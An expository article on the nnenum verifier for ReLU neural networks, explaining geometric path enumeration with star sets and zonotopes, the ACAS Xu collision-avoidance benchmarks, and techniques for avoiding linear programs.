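# Geometric path enumeration and the nnenum neural network verifier

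## What problem does nnenum solve?

nnenum (pronounced en-en-en-um) is a computer program that checks what a trained neural network can and cannot output. Its user supplies a network, a region of possible inputs and a description of the outputs that must never occur. nnenum then tries to prove that no input in the region leads to such an output, or to find one that does. Stanley Bak, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University in New York State, wrote the program in Python. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, published its exact search method, and *nnenum* (2021) describes a faster mode that starts from approximations. According to Bak, in *nnenum*, the tool's web page, it reads networks stored in ONNX, a common exchange format, and relies on the free solver GLPK for linear programs.

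Engineers usually judge a network by running it on many examples. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the space of inputs is effectively infinite. A network can therefore pass every test and still fail on an untested input. A proof about the whole region rules out such failures within it.

### The verification problem

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Layer i multiplies the list by a weight matrix Wᵢ, adds a bias vector bᵢ, and then applies an activation function to each entry. nnenum handles networks whose activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero:

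x⁽ⁱ⁾ = Wᵢ yᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ,  yᵢ = ReLU(x⁽ⁱ⁾) = max(x⁽ⁱ⁾, 0)

Here y₀ is the input, and each entry of yᵢ corresponds to one neuron. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so that outputs can be negative. Everything except the ReLU is an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). If we knew the sign of every neuron's input in advance, the whole network would reduce to a single affine map and the problem would be easy.

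The input set I contains the inputs of interest, and the unsafe set U contains the forbidden outputs. Bak and colleagues assume that linear inequalities define both sets, so each is a polytope, a flat-sided region in any number of dimensions. The verification problem is to decide whether any input in I produces an output in U. Such an input is a counterexample.

Many practical questions fit this form. One example is showing that small changes to an image don't change the label a classifier gives it. Here I is the box of all images whose pixels each differ from the given image's by at most some ε, and U is the set of outputs where a wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. U is a union of polytopes, one for each wrong label, and the verifier can check them one at a time.

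### Soundness, completeness and hardness

A verifier is sound if it never reports that an unsafe network is safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite and correct answer. Liu and colleagues describe this as never returning "unknown" or reporting a violation that does not exist.

Many verifiers are sound but not complete. They compute an overapproximation, a set that contains every reachable output and possibly some unreachable ones. If this set doesn't intersect U, the network is safe. If it does, the verifier can't tell whether the network is safe, because the overlap may contain only outputs the network cannot produce. Exact analysis avoids this problem but can be very slow. Bak aimed to make nnenum faster by using approximations while keeping it complete.

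No complete verifier can be fast on everything, at least if most computer scientists are right about P and NP. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave the argument, which turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each an "or" of three variables or their negations, and the puzzle is to find true/false values that satisfy all of them. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

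1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 if at least one of the three q's is 1, and 0 if all are 0, and it needs only one ReLU. Negation is 1 − q. Add up the results of n clauses, and the sum reaches n exactly when every clause holds. A fast way to decide whether some input brings the output to n would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, and with it every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

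The published proof had two gaps. A network's inputs are real numbers, so Katz and colleagues added a test to force each input close to 0 or 1, but the test also lets ½ through. With x = ½, the network accepts the contradiction "x and not x". Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired the reduction in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that the problem is no harder than NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing a violating input and running the network on it, but they gave no argument that a violating input with a short description exists. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative. This leaves a linear program (LP), the problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear function under linear constraints, which can be solved in polynomial time. Finding a violating input is therefore still NP-complete,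 and it is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

NP-completeness describes only the worst case, though. The networks people care about may still be manageable, and there are known reasons why some should be. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem becomes polynomial once the number of ReLU neurons is bounded. Having few inputs also helps. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, the number of linear regions grows no faster than n^((ℓ−1)d). For fixed d and ℓ this is polynomial in n, and one can in principle check every region. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this brute-force approach is essentially the best possible in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (roughly, that 3-SAT takes exponential time).

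Such bounds are very loose. The networks that Bak and colleagues used as their test case have 5 inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the formula gives 50³⁰, about 10⁵¹. Counting on/off choices for 300 neurons gives 2³⁰⁰, about 10⁹⁰. An activation path is a combination of on/off states, one for each ReLU neuron in the network, that at least one input in the input set produces. On one of the harder instances, nnenum found 484,555 activation paths, which a laptop can handle. Theory alone would not have predicted so few paths, which is why so much of the evidence about nnenum comes from benchmarks.

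### Zonotopes and star sets

nnenum pushes the whole input set through the network at once and splits it wherever a neuron could be either on or off. For this it needs a way of writing down sets that makes each step cheap. A plain list of linear inequalities is a poor choice: to apply a layer's matrix to a polytope in that form, one generally has to convert it to a list of corners and back, which is slow in high dimensions.

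A zonotope is the image of a box under an affine map:

Z = { c + Gα : α ∈ [−1, 1]ᵖ }

The centre c is a point in n dimensions, and the generator matrix G has n rows and p columns, the generators g₁, …, gₚ. A star set, written (c, G, P), has the same form, except that α ranges over any polytope P instead of a box:

S = { c + Gα : α ∈ P }

A star set is also called an AH-polytope or a constrained zonotope (Bak and Tran, 2022, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*). To turn the input set I into a star set, nnenum sets c to zero, G to the identity matrix and P to I. The variables α are then the network's inputs, and remain so throughout.

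The method needs three operations on these sets.

Applying an **affine map** x ↦ Ax + b to every point of the set turns c into Ac + b and G into AG. The underlying box or polytope does not change. When a set with 5 inputs enters a layer of 50 neurons, G grows from 5 rows to 50 but keeps its 5 columns. Switching a neuron off is also an affine map, where A is the identity matrix with a single 1 replaced by 0.

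**Optimization in a direction.** To learn whether a neuron's input can be positive, negative or both, one needs the largest and smallest value of one coordinate over the set. More generally, one maximizes v·x for some direction v. Since v·x = v·c + Σ αᵢ(v·gᵢ), and each αᵢ in a zonotope moves freely between −1 and 1, the best choice is to give every αᵢ the sign of v·gᵢ. The maximum over a zonotope is therefore

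v·c + Σ |v·gᵢ|

and the minimum is the same with a minus sign before the sum. In a star set the constraints of P tie the αᵢ to one another, so no such shortcut exists in general. One has to solve an LP: maximize (Gᵀv)·α over α in P, then add v·c. This takes far longer than adding up p numbers.

**Intersection with a half-space.** Splitting a set means keeping only the points on one side of a plane, those with d·x ≤ e for some vector d and number e. For a star set one substitutes x = c + Gα and moves the constant to the right:

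(dG)α ≤ e − d·c

This is a linear inequality in α that expresses the half-space as a constraint in the p-dimensional space of the inputs rather than the n-dimensional space of the neurons. Adding it to the inequalities that define P gives the exact intersection without changing c or G.

A zonotope cannot do this in general. If c + Gα belongs to it, so does c − Gα, which makes every zonotope symmetric about its centre, and a cut usually destroys the symmetry. Take c = (1, 0) and let G have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so that

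x₁ = 1 + α₁ + α₂,  x₂ = α₁ − α₂

with both α's between −1 and 1. The formula for zonotopes puts x₁ between −1 and 3, so a ReLU on x₁ could be on or off. Consider the "off" side, x₁ ≤ 0. Pulled back, it reads α₁ + α₂ ≤ −1, which leaves a triangle in one corner of the square, with vertices (−1, −1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A star set stores the triangle by adding one inequality. No zonotope equals it, because a triangle has no centre of symmetry. A verifier that went on using the uncut zonotope would believe that x₂ can reach 2, when over the triangle it reaches only 1.

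The last step, the comparison with U, uses the same operations. nnenum adds the inequalities of U to the polytope of a star set from the final layer, then solves an LP to check whether any α satisfies them all. Any such α is a network input and a counterexample. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues showed in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* that the star sets together yield every counterexample in the input set. Bak and colleagues set out to speed up the exact method from that paper.

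### The ACAS Xu benchmarks

Bak and colleagues measured their improvements on the ACAS Xu networks, a family of small neural networks for steering drones away from other aircraft. ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system. Its designers computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the scores in a table. Even after they reduced the table by a factor of 180, it held 600 million numbers and took up over 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen trained a 2.4 MB neural network to imitate the table. Its advisories differed from the table's in about 2% of situations, and computing them took 50 times as long as looking them up. To recover the speed, they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination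 of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft are no longer vertically separated (nine values). "Network 4-2" is for the fourth previous advisory and the second time value.

Each network that Katz and colleagues verified has 5 inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which it appears, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has 300 ReLU neurons, in six layers of 50. The 5 outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (do nothing), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

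Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks ought to have. Properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network. Most of the measurements on nnenum use the first four:

| Property | Encounter | Requirement | Networks that violate it, of 45 (Bak and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder far away and much slower | Score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1500 | 0 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst option | 39 |
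| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | "Clear of conflict" is not the best option | 3 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | "Clear of conflict" is not the best option | 3 |

Property 3 requires the network to command a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the drone. It applies when the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the intruder is within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, its heading is nearly opposite the drone's, and both aircraft fly at 960 feet per second or more. These bounds form a box in five dimensions. Four linear inequalities define the unsafe set, which consists of the outputs where "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the four turns.

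Some of the properties are less meaningful than others. Bak and colleagues call property 1 strange, because the advisory depends only on the order of the scores. On network 1-1, the score in question never reaches 1, while the property's threshold is 1500. Katz and colleagues decided that violations of property 2 were acceptable, since the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. All ten properties concern a single run of a single network, but whether the aircraft miss each other depends on how they move and on the advisories that follow. Bak and Tran later modelled the flight as well. Even with perfect sensors and an intruder that only flies straight, they found cases in which the networks steered the drone into a collision.

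The set has held up better as a test of verifiers. Katz and colleagues originally left out some networks for properties 2 to 4, but later work, including that of Bak and colleagues, tested all four properties on all 45 networks. Of these 180 instances, Bak and colleagues found 135 safe and 45 unsafe. The original verification times ran from seconds to days, and Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, could not solve four of the instances of property 1. On the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested for property 2, they reported 35 violations, while Bak and colleagues found 34.

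## How does geometric path enumeration work?

Geometric path enumeration follows a star set through the network and splits it wherever a neuron could be either on or off. Earlier work used polyhedra (polytopes that may be unbounded) instead of star sets. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) proved in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* that if the inputs to a ReLU network form a union of polyhedra, then so do the outputs of every layer. Tran, Musau and colleagues split polyhedra neuron by neuron in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2019), but their method was slow, largely because of time-consuming conversions that star sets avoid. The same year, Tran and colleagues replaced the polyhedra with star sets in the paper on star-based reachability. This made exact analysis of the ACAS Xu networks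 more than 70 times faster on average. Both versions are part of NNV, a Matlab tool that Tran, Yang and colleagues describe in *NNV* (2020). nnenum uses the star-set version.

### The algorithm

Bak and colleagues write the method as a loop over a waiting list. Each entry on the list is a record with three parts: a layer, a neuron in that layer, and a star set (c, G, P) of the values the network can have at that point. At the start there is one record, for layer 0, whose star set is the input set I. The program then repeats these steps:

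1. Take a record off the list. If there is none left, report "safe" and stop.
2. If the record has passed the last layer, compare its star set with the unsafe set U. If they intersect, report "unsafe" and stop. If they don't, discard the record and go back to step 1.
3. If the record is at the start of a layer, apply the layer's affine map to the star set.
4. Find out which signs the next neuron's input xⱼ can take over the star set, apply the ReLU, and put the result back on the list.

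Step 4 has three cases. If xⱼ is never negative, the ReLU leaves the star set unchanged. If xⱼ is never positive, the ReLU outputs zero for every point, so the program sets the j-th entry of c and the j-th row of G to zero.

If xⱼ can have either sign, the neuron is undecided and the program copies the record. It adds the constraint xⱼ ≥ 0 to one copy and xⱼ ≤ 0 to the other. Writing cⱼ for the j-th entry of c and Gⱼ for the j-th row of G, the constraints on α are

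Gⱼα ≥ −cⱼ  and  Gⱼα ≤ −cⱼ

Each child therefore gets one more inequality in P. The positive child keeps c and G unchanged, while the negative child has row j of both set to zero. Both children go back on the list to be processed at neuron j + 1. Points with xⱼ = 0 belong to both children, which is harmless because the ReLU maps xⱼ to zero either way.

Finding the signs of xⱼ can require solving two linear programs, but nnenum has faster tests that often make these unnecessary. Neurons in the same layer can be handled in any order because, as Tran, Musau and colleagues note, the order changes the intermediate sets but not the layer's final output.

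In the original version, Tran and colleagues go through the network layer by layer and compute all the output sets before comparing any of them with U. This lets them reuse the output sets for properties that share an input set, such as ACAS Xu properties 1 and 2. The loop above checks each set as soon as it is finished, so it can stop at the first counterexample.

### An example with two neurons

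Take a network with two inputs between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons and one output:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂,  h₂ = x₁ − x₂,  y = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂)

Suppose outputs of 2.5 or more are unsafe. The first star set has c = (0, 0), the identity matrix as G, and the square −1 ≤ α₁, α₂ ≤ 1 as P. The first affine map does not change c or P, but it changes the rows of G to (1, 1) and (1, −1).

Over the square, h₁ = α₁ + α₂ ranges from −2 to 2, so the first neuron is undecided. The split cuts the square along its diagonal into two triangles. The "on" triangle has corners (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where h₂ = α₁ − α₂ equals 0, 2 and −2, so the second neuron is undecided there. It is also undecided in the "off" triangle, and two more splits leave four star sets, one for each activation path. All four have centre zero.

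| h₁, h₂ | Inequalities added to the square | Corners of P | Rows of G after the ReLUs | y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 2x₁ | 0 to 2 |
| on, off | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) | (1, 1), (0, 0) | x₁ + x₂ | 0 to 2 |
| off, on | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 | (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, −1) | (0, 0), (1, −1) | x₁ − x₂ | 0 to 2 |
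| off, off | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The output layer adds the two rows of G. On the first path, this gives the row (2, 0), so y = 2α₁. The other paths work the same way.

For the final check, the program adds the inequality y ≥ 2.5 to each P and looks for a solution. On the first path, the inequality becomes 2α₁ ≥ 2.5, or α₁ ≥ 1.25, which no point in the square satisfies. On the second and third paths, it becomes α₁ + α₂ ≥ 2.5 and α₁ − α₂ ≥ 2.5, but neither left side can exceed 2. On the last path, it becomes 0 ≥ 2.5, which is false. No path has a solution, so the network is safe.

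A cruder method that bounds the two neurons separately could fail here. Both h₁ and h₂ can reach 2, so it would give y ≤ 4, which doesn't rule out 2.5. But they can't both reach 2 at the same input, because h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁. The star set preserves this relationship because it expresses both neurons in terms of the same α.

### Why the answer is correct

The loop always ends because every pass either moves a record forward in the network or discards it, and when a record splits, both children are further along than their parent. In a network with N neurons, a record can split at most N times, so at most 2ᴺ sets reach the output.

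To see why the answer is correct, consider any record (c, G, P). Every α in P is an input from I, and c + Gα is exactly what the network computes from α at that stage. Both facts hold at the start, where c is zero, G is the identity and P is I. An affine map preserves them, and so does setting a row to zero where the ReLU outputs zero. A split only removes points from P, and any point it removes from one child stays in the other, so no input is lost.

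If the program reports "safe", every input in I has ended up in some output set, and none of these sets touches U. If it reports "unsafe", the offending point is an output that the network really produces. The method is therefore sound, and since it always finishes, it is also complete. (This assumes exact arithmetic, which nnenum's LP solver does not use.)

Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that inputs sharing a path always form a convex set, so one polytope per path is enough. The inequalities collected along the path describe this set, apart from boundary points that neighbouring paths share.

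Any α that the final LP finds is itself the network input, so no extra work is needed to get a counterexample. Suppose the example's threshold were 1.5 instead of 2.5. The first path would then require α₁ ≥ 0.75, and the solver could return α = (1, 0). Running the network on this input gives ReLU(1) + ReLU(1) = 2, which confirms the violation.

If the program carries on instead of stopping, it finds every counterexample. With the threshold at 1.5, they form three regions:

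- on the first path, the part of the triangle with α₁ ≥ 0.75
- on the second, the small triangle with corners (0.75, 0.75), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1)
- on the third, its mirror image below the horizontal axis.

Tran and colleagues did this for a modified version of property 3 on ACAS Xu network 2-8. Of the 421 output sets, 60 reached the unsafe region, and constructing the corresponding set of inputs took about one second. They note that random simulation can often find a single counterexample quickly, but finding all of them is much harder.

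In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*, Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023) used the same construction on a small thermostat controller. The network should turn the heater off when the room is between 22 and 23 °C, but two of the output sets had it on, and they traced these back to the inputs responsible. They also extended the algorithm to other activation functions made of straight pieces. The "leaky" ReLU, for example, multiplies negative numbers by a small constant γ instead of replacing them with zero, so the only change is to multiply the negative child's row by γ.

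Keeping the link to the inputs can require more sets. In the two-neuron example, the star-set algorithm keeps all four sets. The polyhedron method of Tran, Musau and colleagues can reduce them to one, because it discards one child of a split if the other contains it. Switching h₁ off flattens half of the set onto the line h₁ = 0, where it coincides with an edge of the other half, so the method can discard it. The same happens at h₂. The remaining triangle, with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), is enough to show that y never exceeds 2, but it no longer shows which inputs took which path.

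### How many paths are there?

The number of paths largely determines the running time. A split happens only when both children contain points, and later steps never empty a set. Every record therefore leads to at least one output set, and a complete run that ends with k output sets has made exactly k − 1 splits. nnenum's improvements to exact analysis reduce the time spent on each path, but Bak and colleagues stress that they cannot control the number of paths.

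Checking a single path takes fairly little compute. Tran and colleagues show that, in the worst case, verification amounts to solving 2ᴺ linear feasibility problems. Each has as many variables as the input star set (five for ACAS Xu) and at most N + p + s inequalities, where p inequalities define the input set and s define the unsafe set. For property 3 on an ACAS Xu network, each problem has five variables and at most 300 + 10 + 4 = 314 inequalities. That is small for an LP solver, but solving 2³⁰⁰ such problems would be infeasible.

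The real counts are far lower. Property 9 on network 3-3 has 338,600 paths. NNV and nnenum implement the same method separately and both report this number, which helps confirm it. Property 2 on network 4-2 has 484,555 paths, and a single laptop core needed about 1.4 milliseconds for each. Property 7 is much harder because its input set is the whole input space of network 1-9. nnenum explored hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation.

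Geometry explains part of the gap between these numbers and 2³⁰⁰. In the first layer, each neuron switches between on and off along a hyperplane (a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the input space). *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives a classical result by Zaslavsky: m hyperplanes cut a d-dimensional space into at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

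regions, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from m. For 50 neurons and 5 inputs this is 2,369,936, compared with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, on/off combinations.

The number of regions is harder to bound in later layers. A later neuron's boundary is flat within any region where all earlier neurons keep their state, but it can bend where it crosses into the next region. If each layer split every existing region into as many pieces as the formula allows, six layers of 50 neurons would give about 10³⁸ paths.

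Hanin and Rolnick argue that typical networks come nowhere near this. They prove that in a network with random weights and biases, under mild conditions, the average number of regions in a cube of inputs is at most

(TN)ᵈ / d!

per unit of volume, where N is the number of neurons, d the number of inputs and T a constant that depends on how the weights and biases are distributed. The depth of the network does not appear in the formula. To create many regions, a typical neuron's input would have to cross zero again and again as the network's input changes. That takes either very steep slopes or slopes that are carefully coordinated across neurons, and neither is likely at random.

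Training could change this, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions in networks learning to recognize handwritten digits. On two-dimensional slices of the input space, the count started near N²/2 and changed little over 20 passes through the data.

They also give a rougher estimate for the whole input space, Nᵈ/d!, where N is the number of neurons and d is the number of inputs. With 300 neurons and 5 inputs, this is about 20 billion. The estimate is only a heuristic and was not designed for ACAS Xu, but it fits the observed counts of hundreds of millions of paths in an unfinished search of the whole space and a few hundred thousand in smaller boxes. The exponent is d, which suggests that a network with hundreds of inputs could have vastly more paths than an ACAS Xu network of the same size.

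The number of paths can also exceed the number of linear pieces in the function that the network computes. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs and six ReLU neurons that computes max(−x₂, min(0, −x₁)). This function has three pieces, on which it equals 0, −x₁ and −x₂. On a box around the origin, path enumeration produces five sets, because three different paths all lead to the formula −x₂. (Two more on/off combinations occur only on the line x₂ = 0, which the five sets already cover.)

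Knowing the number of paths in advance would be useful, but there is probably no fast way to compute it in general. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether the network's function has more than one linear piece is NP-hard.

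## How does nnenum avoid solving linear programs?

Most steps of the path enumeration loop are fast. Moving a star set from one hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network to the next takes one product of a 50 × 50 matrix and a 50 × 5 matrix. Switching a neuron off is even simpler, and comparing the result with the unsafe set takes one LP per path. The slow step is finding which signs each neuron's input can have before its ReLU. This takes two LPs per neuron, so a path through 300 neurons can need 600 LPs, although paths share the LPs solved before they separate. The LPs also grow, because each split adds an inequality to P.

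In the slides for the talk *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak (2020) reports that the program at first spent most of its time making unnecessary copies. After that, it spent most of its time solving linear programs (LPs) to bound each neuron's input. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to check whether two networks behave alike. It also identifies the time spent on LPs as a bottleneck, along with the number of splits.

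Exact analysis can't change the number of splits, but it can solve fewer LPs, because it only needs to know which signs each ReLU's input can take, and that usually doesn't require exact bounds. Bak and colleagues developed a series of sign tests that use this. All the tests give the same answer for a given neuron (never negative, never positive, or undecided), so the program explores the same paths whichever test it uses.

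### From two LPs to one

The simplest test, Copy, makes two copies of the star set. It adds xⱼ ≤ 0 to one and xⱼ ≥ 0 to the other, then uses an LP to check whether each copy still contains a point. If both do, the neuron is undecided. This is correct by definition, but the program has to copy the set and add an inequality even when the neuron doesn't split.

Bounds computes the minimum and maximum of xⱼ over the star set without changing the set. If the minimum is zero or more, the neuron is on, and if the maximum is zero or less, it is off. The two tests agree because a set contains a point with xⱼ ≤ 0 exactly when its minimum is at most zero. Bounds still solves two LPs, and it finds the exact extremes even though only their signs matter. Tran and colleagues had already recommended computing these ranges, but they didn't measure how much time it saved.

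Computing the minimum first can avoid one LP. If the minimum is positive, the neuron is always on and the maximum isn't needed. But for a neuron that is always off, it would be better to start with the maximum, and an undecided neuron still needs both.

The next test, Sim, chooses the correct side using a witness point, which is a concrete point in the current star set. The witness starts as a point in the input set, such as the centre if the set is a box. Whenever the program applies an affine map to the star set or switches a neuron off, it does the same to the witness. In effect, it runs the network on one input alongside the whole set.

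Suppose the witness point has xⱼ > 0. Then xⱼ can certainly be positive, and the only open question is whether it can also be negative. The program computes the minimum:

- If the minimum is zero or more, the neuron is on.
- If it is below zero, the neuron is undecided. The maximum must be positive, since it is at least as large as the witness point's value, so there is no need to compute it.

When the witness point has xⱼ < 0, the program computes the maximum instead. In both cases it solves only one LP. It needs two only when xⱼ is exactly zero at the witness point, because that point doesn't show whether xⱼ can be negative or positive.

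After a split, each child needs its own witness point. The old point stays with the child on its side of the plane. The other child gets the point where the LP reached its minimum or maximum, which is on the opposite side. Solving the LP already produced this point, so getting it takes no extra computation.

In the two-neuron network from the previous section, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ on the square where both inputs range from −1 to 1. The witness point (0.5, 0.2) gives h₁ = 0.7, so h₁ can be positive. One LP finds that the minimum of h₁ is −2, at (−1, −1), so h₁ can also be negative and the neuron is undecided. After the split, (0.5, 0.2) is the witness for the "on" triangle and (−1, −1) is the witness for the "off" triangle.

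In the "on" triangle, the witness point has h₂ = 0.3. A second LP finds a minimum of −2, so the second neuron is undecided there. In the "off" triangle, the witness point has h₂ = −1 − (−1) = 0, which doesn't show whether h₂ can be positive or negative there, so the program needs two more LPs. The total is four, compared with six for Bounds. Exact zeros like this come from the round numbers in the example and should be rare with trained weights.

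### From one LP to none

A witness point can prove that a neuron's input can take a certain sign, but not that it can't. For that, nnenum uses a zonotope that contains the star set. Finding the zonotope's bounds doesn't require an LP, only a sum with one term for each column of G (see the first section), which is five terms for an ACAS Xu network.

If the input set is a box, the first zonotope is the input set itself. Otherwise, it is a box around the input set, which the program finds by solving LPs. The program then applies the same affine maps to the zonotope as to the star set, including those that switch neurons off. A zonotope generally can't represent the result of a split exactly, so the program passes the whole zonotope to both children.

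This is safe because a split only removes points, so if the star set was inside the zonotope before the split, each of the smaller star sets is too. When every point of the zonotope has xⱼ ≥ 0, the same is true of the star set, so the neuron is on and the program doesn't need to solve an LP. The "off" case works the same way. If xⱼ takes both signs in the zonotope, this may be only because of points outside the star set, so the program falls back on LPs. Bak and colleagues call this kind of quick first check a prefilter. They tried it with both fallbacks, Bounds and Sim, and named the combinations Zono-Bounds and Zono-Sim.

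The prefilter avoids LPs only for neurons that turn out not to split. To establish that a neuron is undecided, Zono-Sim has to show that the neuron's input can take both signs. The witness point shows one sign, and an LP has to show the other. A complete run therefore solves at least one LP per split, or almost half a million LPs for property 2 on network 4-2.

### Testing a whole layer at once

The program described so far tests each neuron only when it reaches that neuron. If earlier neurons in the layer have caused splits, it repeats the test in every resulting set. Much of this work is unnecessary, because a neuron that can't be negative anywhere in a set can't be negative in any part of that set.

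The Eager version therefore tests all neurons in a layer immediately after the layer's affine map and stores the results. When a set splits, both children inherit these results, because a neuron that was on or off throughout the parent has the same state throughout each child. The program retests only the later neurons in the layer that were undecided, since they may be decided in the smaller sets.

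Suppose a layer has 50 neurons. The first three are undecided in every set that reaches them, and each of the other 47 always has the same sign. Testing neurons one at a time takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 tests for the first three and leaves eight sets. Each set then needs 47 more tests, for a total of 7 + 8 × 47 = 383. Eager first tests all 50 neurons. After the first split, it retests the two remaining undecided neurons in each of the two new sets. After the next splits, it retests the last undecided neuron in each of the four sets, for a total of 50 + 4 + 4 = 58.

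If the three undecided neurons come last instead, Eager still takes 58 tests, while testing one at a time takes 47 + 7 = 54. Eager also has to store the results and copy them at every split. Whether it is faster overall depends on how the undecided neurons are distributed, so Bak and colleagues had to find out by measuring.

### Shrinking the box behind the zonotope

The zonotope prefilter can become less effective after many splits, because each split shrinks the star set but not the zonotope. The zonotope may then contain values of both signs for almost every neuron, so the program computes the sums and still has to solve the LPs.

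Domain contraction reduces this problem. Although the program can't cut the zonotope exactly, it can shrink the box behind it. To do so, it uses what Bak and colleagues call an offset zonotope, in which each αₖ ranges from lₖ to uₖ instead of from −1 to 1. The bounds are still simple sums. The maximum of xⱼ is

cⱼ + Σ max(Gⱼₖ lₖ, Gⱼₖ uₖ)

and the minimum has "min" in place of "max".

An offset zonotope can describe exactly the same sets as an ordinary one, but it takes less memory. It can start with the same centre c and generator matrix G as the star set, namely zero and the identity matrix. Both sets go through the same affine maps, so they continue to share c and G, and the program stores them only once. The only difference is that α ranges over the polytope P in the star set and over a box in the zonotope. As long as the box contains P, the zonotope contains the star set. Contraction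 means moving the sides of the box inwards after a split without cutting into P.

**Contract-Simple** uses only the inequality that the split has just added. Write it as f·α ≤ g, where f has one entry for each input. The task is to find the smallest box around the part of the old box that satisfies the inequality:

1. Find the corner v of the box where f·α is smallest. Its k-th coordinate is lₖ if fₖ ≥ 0 and uₖ otherwise.
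2. If f·v > g, no point of the box satisfies the inequality, and the set is empty.
3. For each k with fₖ ≠ 0, start at v and move along the k-th coordinate until f·α reaches g. This happens at t = vₖ + (g − f·v)/fₖ.
4. If fₖ is positive and t is below uₖ, lower uₖ to t. If fₖ is negative and t is above lₖ, raise lₖ to t.

When all other coordinates take their values in v, their contribution to f·α is as small as possible, so αₖ can go as far as possible. Any point beyond t would violate the inequality whatever the other coordinates were. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) proves that this gives the tightest possible box for a single inequality, and that the number of operations grows linearly with the number of inputs. The order of the coordinates doesn't matter, because the algorithm never moves a bound that it used in v.

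For example, take the box [−1, 1]² and a split with α₁ + α₂ + 1 ≤ 0, which gives f = (1, 1) and g = −1. The corner v is (−1, −1), where f·v = −2. For both coordinates, t = −1 + (−1 + 2)/1 = 0, so the box shrinks to [−1, 0]². Suppose a later neuron has the input α₁ − 0.2. Over the old box, this input ranged from −1.2 to 0.8, so nnenum would have had to solve an LP. Over the new box, it ranges from −1.2 to −0.2, so the neuron is off and no LP is needed.

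This is the triangle from the first section, where the uncut zonotope gave a maximum of 2 for x₂ = α₁ − α₂. Over the contracted box, the maximum is 0 − (−1) = 1, which is the true value.

The other child's box does not shrink, because the constraint α₁ + α₂ ≥ −1 cuts off one corner of the square but leaves a region that still touches all four sides. Even a cut through the middle may not shrink the box. Splitting the two-neuron network along α₁ + α₂ = 0 leaves two triangles, and the smallest box around each is the whole square. In general, a plane f·α = 0 through the centre of the box [−1, 1]ᵖ shrinks it along coordinate k only if |fₖ| is larger than the sum of the other |fᵢ|. This becomes less likely as the number of inputs grows, unless one input dominates.

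**Contract-LP** finds the smallest and largest value of every αₖ subject to all the inequalities in P, which gives the smallest box that contains P. With p inputs this takes 2p LPs, or ten for an ACAS Xu network.

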